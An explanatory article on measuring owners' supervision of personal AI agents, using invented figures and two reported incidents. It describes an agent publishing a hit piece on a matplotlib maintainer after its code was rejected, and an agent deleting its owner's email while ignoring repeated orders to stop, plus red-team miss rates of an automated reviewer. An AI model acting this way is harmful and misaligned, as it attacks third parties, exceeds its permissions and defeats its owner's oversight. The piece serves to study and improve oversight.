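| Automated reviewer, and the owner answers prompts as before | 88.2% | 10.2% |
| Automated reviewer, and the owner no longer gets prompts | 95% | 10.5% |

*The invented week with and without an automated reviewer.*

Without the prompts, the owner supervises less, but by these figures the risk hardly changes. Someone who receives the agent's emails has reason to care mainly about the right-hand column. The owner needs both columns, because the middle one shows how much protection would remain if the reviewer failed or didn't cover a tool.

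A catch rate of 89% may be too high an estimate for a personal agent, since the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the reviewer with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) independently tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. If a reviewer missed half of all harmful actions, independently of what the owner missed, the combined figure for the invented week would be 44.1%.

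### Which numbers to report together

An owner needs more than one measure, but not many. The following set describes the invented week, and the stop drill result is also invented.

| What to report | Invented week |
|---|---|
| Number of consequential actions | 100 |
| Share of them that the owner decided on beforehand, and the catch rate at prompts | 50%, with a borrowed catch rate of 13.6% |
| Share of the unprompted ones that the owner read about in time, and the catch rate on reading | 20%, with an assumed catch rate of 50% |
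| Share in runs that the owner didn't start | 40% |
| Time to stop the agent after an alarm, from a phone | 3 minutes |
| Expected share unchecked by the owner | 88.2% |
| Expected share unchecked by owner and software together | 88.2%, as there is no automated reviewer |

*A short report on how closely one owner supervises their agent.*

Time between human messages isn't in the set, though the longest gap can help an owner decide when to schedule cron jobs and readings.

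The borrowed and assumed catch rates are the weakest entries, and the owner should replace them with rates they measure themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests replaying near misses from an organization's own history, in addition to planting errors. Reviewers first judge these cases with plenty of time, to establish the right answers. The organization then compares those answers with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. An owner could do the same with prompts from a few months ago that they have forgotten.

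A small test gives only a rough estimate of the unchecked share. If the owner catches 3 of 20 planted errors at prompts, the 95% interval for that catch rate puts the unchecked share between about 77% and 92.5%, even if *d* really is 50%. Without any test, both catch rates could be anywhere from zero to 100%, so we can conclude from the log only that the unchecked share is between 40% and 100%.

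## The measures applied to two reported incidents

In February 2026 two OpenClaw agents made the news, one for publicly attacking a stranger and the other for deleting its owner's email. Neither owner has published a full log, so a score below counts as known only if a public record or a screenshot supports it. A score counts as claimed if it rests only on someone's word, and as unknown otherwise.

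### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

MJ Rathbun was an agent that contributed code to scientific software through the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. According to Willison (2026), it proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post about him.

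The post was about 1,100 words long. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces its opening, which claimed that nothing was wrong with the code and that Shambaugh had decided AI agents weren't welcome. The post also accused him of "gatekeeping".

Shambaugh later reconstructed the agent's GitHub activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in and an apology later in the same period, but the attack stayed online. The agent then kept submitting code to other projects and writing on its blog. Its owner let it run for six days after the attack before coming forward anonymously. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down, and the GitHub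 account became inactive.

### The owner's account

The owner's statement, quoted in The Shamblog, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't reach the owner's personal data. The owner also switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did. These precautions protected the owner but not the people the agent wrote about.

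The owner told the agent to create cron jobs for almost everything, including finding projects, submitting code and answering comments, and to manage those jobs itself. It also had to blog frequently, so the owner could read the blog instead of getting messages. The owner's messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the owner usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

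The agent had been bringing comments to the owner, who could have asked to see a reply before it went out. By telling the agent not to ask, the owner gave up that check, with much the same effect as a standing rule that removes an approval prompt. The owner was in contact with the agent and received its reports, but the agent could publish without the owner checking first. The owner says they did not review the attack before it was published. When the agent passed on the negative reactions, the owner answered only, "you should act more professional".

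Nobody has verified any of this. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner apologized to Shambaugh, but that it is still unclear why the agent kept running for six days.

### Who decided to publish

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the owner directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

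Shambaugh's evidence for an autonomous attack includes the speed of the research and writing, which he thinks a person working by hand couldn't have matched, and that the agent attacked nobody else. However, the owner is anonymous, waited six days, and could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. To support the possibility of an impostor, Shambaugh cites an early estimate, apparently Li's, that people produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. This is weak support because an agent on a timer can also post irregularly.

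The activity record is good evidence against a human posing as the agent, because one person could hardly post at regular intervals for 59 hours. It can't show whether the owner directed the attack, because an order to attack Shambaugh takes seconds to type and the record contains only what the agent did on GitHub, not the messages it received.

Some of the other evidence is less independent than it looks. The copy of the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, on its blog matches the owner's copy except for several missing lines at the end, but the owner could also upload to that blog. The agent also wrote on GitHub that its owner didn't tell it to stop arguing until after the incident. Shambaugh found the comment confused, because the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

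| Measure | MJ Rathbun's score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time between human messages | No figure; the owner describes short replies to the agent's reports | Claimed; the times are unknown |
| Share of consequential actions in scheduled runs | Close to 100% | Claimed; the activity at all hours is consistent with it |
| Share of consequential actions approved beforehand | 0% for the attack, and probably close to 0% overall | Claimed |
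| Share of unprompted consequential actions read in time | 0% for the attack | Claimed; the rest is unknown |

*MJ Rathbun on the four measures, if the owner's account is true.*

The last score is low even if the owner read the blog every hour, because deleting the post after Shambaugh had seen it could limit the harm but not undo it. Shambaugh has published the agent's GitHub data, so an outsider can count many of its consequential actions, which is rarely possible with a personal agent. But only the owner can tell which of those actions the owner checked.

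If the owner ordered the attack, the table is wrong, because the post would count as approved beforehand. Closer supervision would not have protected Shambaugh in that case. All four measures assume that the owner would want to stop the harm.

### The deleted email

Summer Yue, who had to run to her computer to stop her agent, directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Nearly everything known about her case comes from what she posted in February 2026, and the extent of the loss is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of them, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound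 great*, reports that it deleted the entire inbox.

Yue gave the instruction in the chat. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email in other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox. By her own description, which Willison reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox.

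Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program condenses the earlier conversation to make room in the model's input. She wrote that her instruction was lost during compaction. This is plausible, but she has not published the condensed text, and she was unsure of part of the explanation. Before the incident, she had deleted every line she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to be proactive, but she thought she might have missed something.

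Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its keep list. After her first two orders to stop, it was still planning to loop until everything old was gone.

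More than two minutes passed between her first message and her last. No account gives the time she reached the computer and killed the processes, so her full time to stop is unknown. If the loop ran inside a single command, a log would show one action no matter how many emails it deleted. In that case, even a message that the agent obeyed might have prevented only the next command.

### Approval by instruction and approval enforced by software

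Yue's rule was a sentence in a conversation, and it worked only as long as the model received and followed it. The program had no setting that required her permission for deletions, so once the model no longer received the sentence, nothing prevented the deletions.

An instruction lost from the conversation can't stop a deletion, but an approval rule in the software still can. According to OpenClaw's documentation from after the incident, the machine that will execute a command first checks it against a policy stored in a database outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove the policy. If nobody answers an approval prompt, the software blocks the command by default.

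| | Rule written in a prompt | Rule enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the chat or an instruction file | In the program's settings |
| After compaction | A rule in the chat may be lost | Unchanged |
| If the model disregards it | The action goes ahead | The program still asks or blocks |
| What it can cover | Anything the owner can put into words | Only what the program can recognize, such as a command and its arguments |

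*Two ways of requiring approval.*

The screenshot shows the agent handling the email through shell commands, which such a policy covers. But the owner has to switch it on, because OpenClaw may already have defaulted to no prompts in February. The policy must also be precise. The agent was searching the inbox with one mail program. If it deleted email with the same program, a standing rule that allowed the whole program would have allowed the deletions too. A safer rule would allow only the search command and require approval for the rest. When a line joins several commands, OpenClaw requires each one to match the list of allowed commands.

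In this case an approval prompt would probably have worked, because the agent had labelled its command a "nuclear option" and Yue was at her phone. But if the program had asked about hundreds of emails one by one, she might well have started approving without reading.

Afterward, the agent told Yue that it had saved her rule to memory as a hard rule. Tom's Hardware notes that the contents of MEMORY.md effectively survive compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but it is still text that the model might not follow. MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md included an instruction not to be "an asshole", and if Shambaugh's most likely explanation is right, the agent published the attack anyway. The file also included an instruction to tell the owner about any change to it, yet the owner doesn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added. A program can't easily distinguish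 an insulting post from a progress report, but it can require approval before the agent publishes anything.

Orders to stop also differ in whether the software or the model handles them. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's software itself handles the message "stop". None of her messages consisted of that word alone, so they probably reached the model as ordinary text. OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the built-in phrases in version 2026.2.24-beta.1, which is numbered for the day after her post. The release notes don't mention Yue, but those are two of the three orders she gave. The third, "Stop don't do anything", would probably still not trigger the built-in stop, because the phrase has to stand alone.

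| Measure | The email agent's score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time between human messages | About a minute during the deletions | Known |
| Share of consequential actions in scheduled runs | 0% for the deletions, which followed from a request by message | Claimed |
| Share of consequential actions approved beforehand | 0% for the deletions | Claimed; the figure for the toy inbox is unknown |
| Share of unprompted consequential actions read in time | No figure; Yue saw the deletions as they happened | Known that she saw them; unknown whether she could restore the emails |

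*Yue's agent on the four measures.*

The agent referred to trashing the emails, and mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have recovered them. If she did, she eventually checked these deletions, even though she failed to stop them from her phone.

### Which measures would have given warning

The owners could have worked out most of these scores before anything went wrong.

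| Measure | MJ Rathbun | Yue's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time between human messages | Wrongly reassuring | Wrongly reassuring |
| Share of consequential actions in scheduled runs | Warning | Wrongly reassuring |
| Share of consequential actions approved beforehand | Warning | Depends on what counts as approval |
| Share of unprompted consequential actions read in time | Warning | Unclear |

*What each measure would have told the owner beforehand.*

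For MJ Rathbun, the share approved beforehand is the clearest warning sign, because the owner knew that the agent published without asking. The scheduled share is also a warning sign, but it doesn't identify the missing check. The owner's short replies would have shortened the gaps between messages and made the supervision look closer than it was. The simpler share of outputs read afterward could also have been misleading, since an owner who reads every blog post after it is already public scores 100%.

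Yue started the work herself and wrote to the agent every minute, so message times and triggers would both have suggested close supervision. Approvals are harder to measure because the result depends on which ones the log counts. If she approved the agent's suggestions in the chat during the weeks with the toy inbox, a log that counted those answers would have shown an approval share near 100%, which would have added to the overconfidence she later admitted. A log that counted only approvals the software required would have shown 0% before she connected her real inbox.

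An owner should therefore count an approval only if the program would have blocked the action without it. To test this, they can put a worthless email in a test inbox and tell the agent to delete it without asking. If the email disappears without an approval prompt, every earlier approval depended on the model following an instruction.
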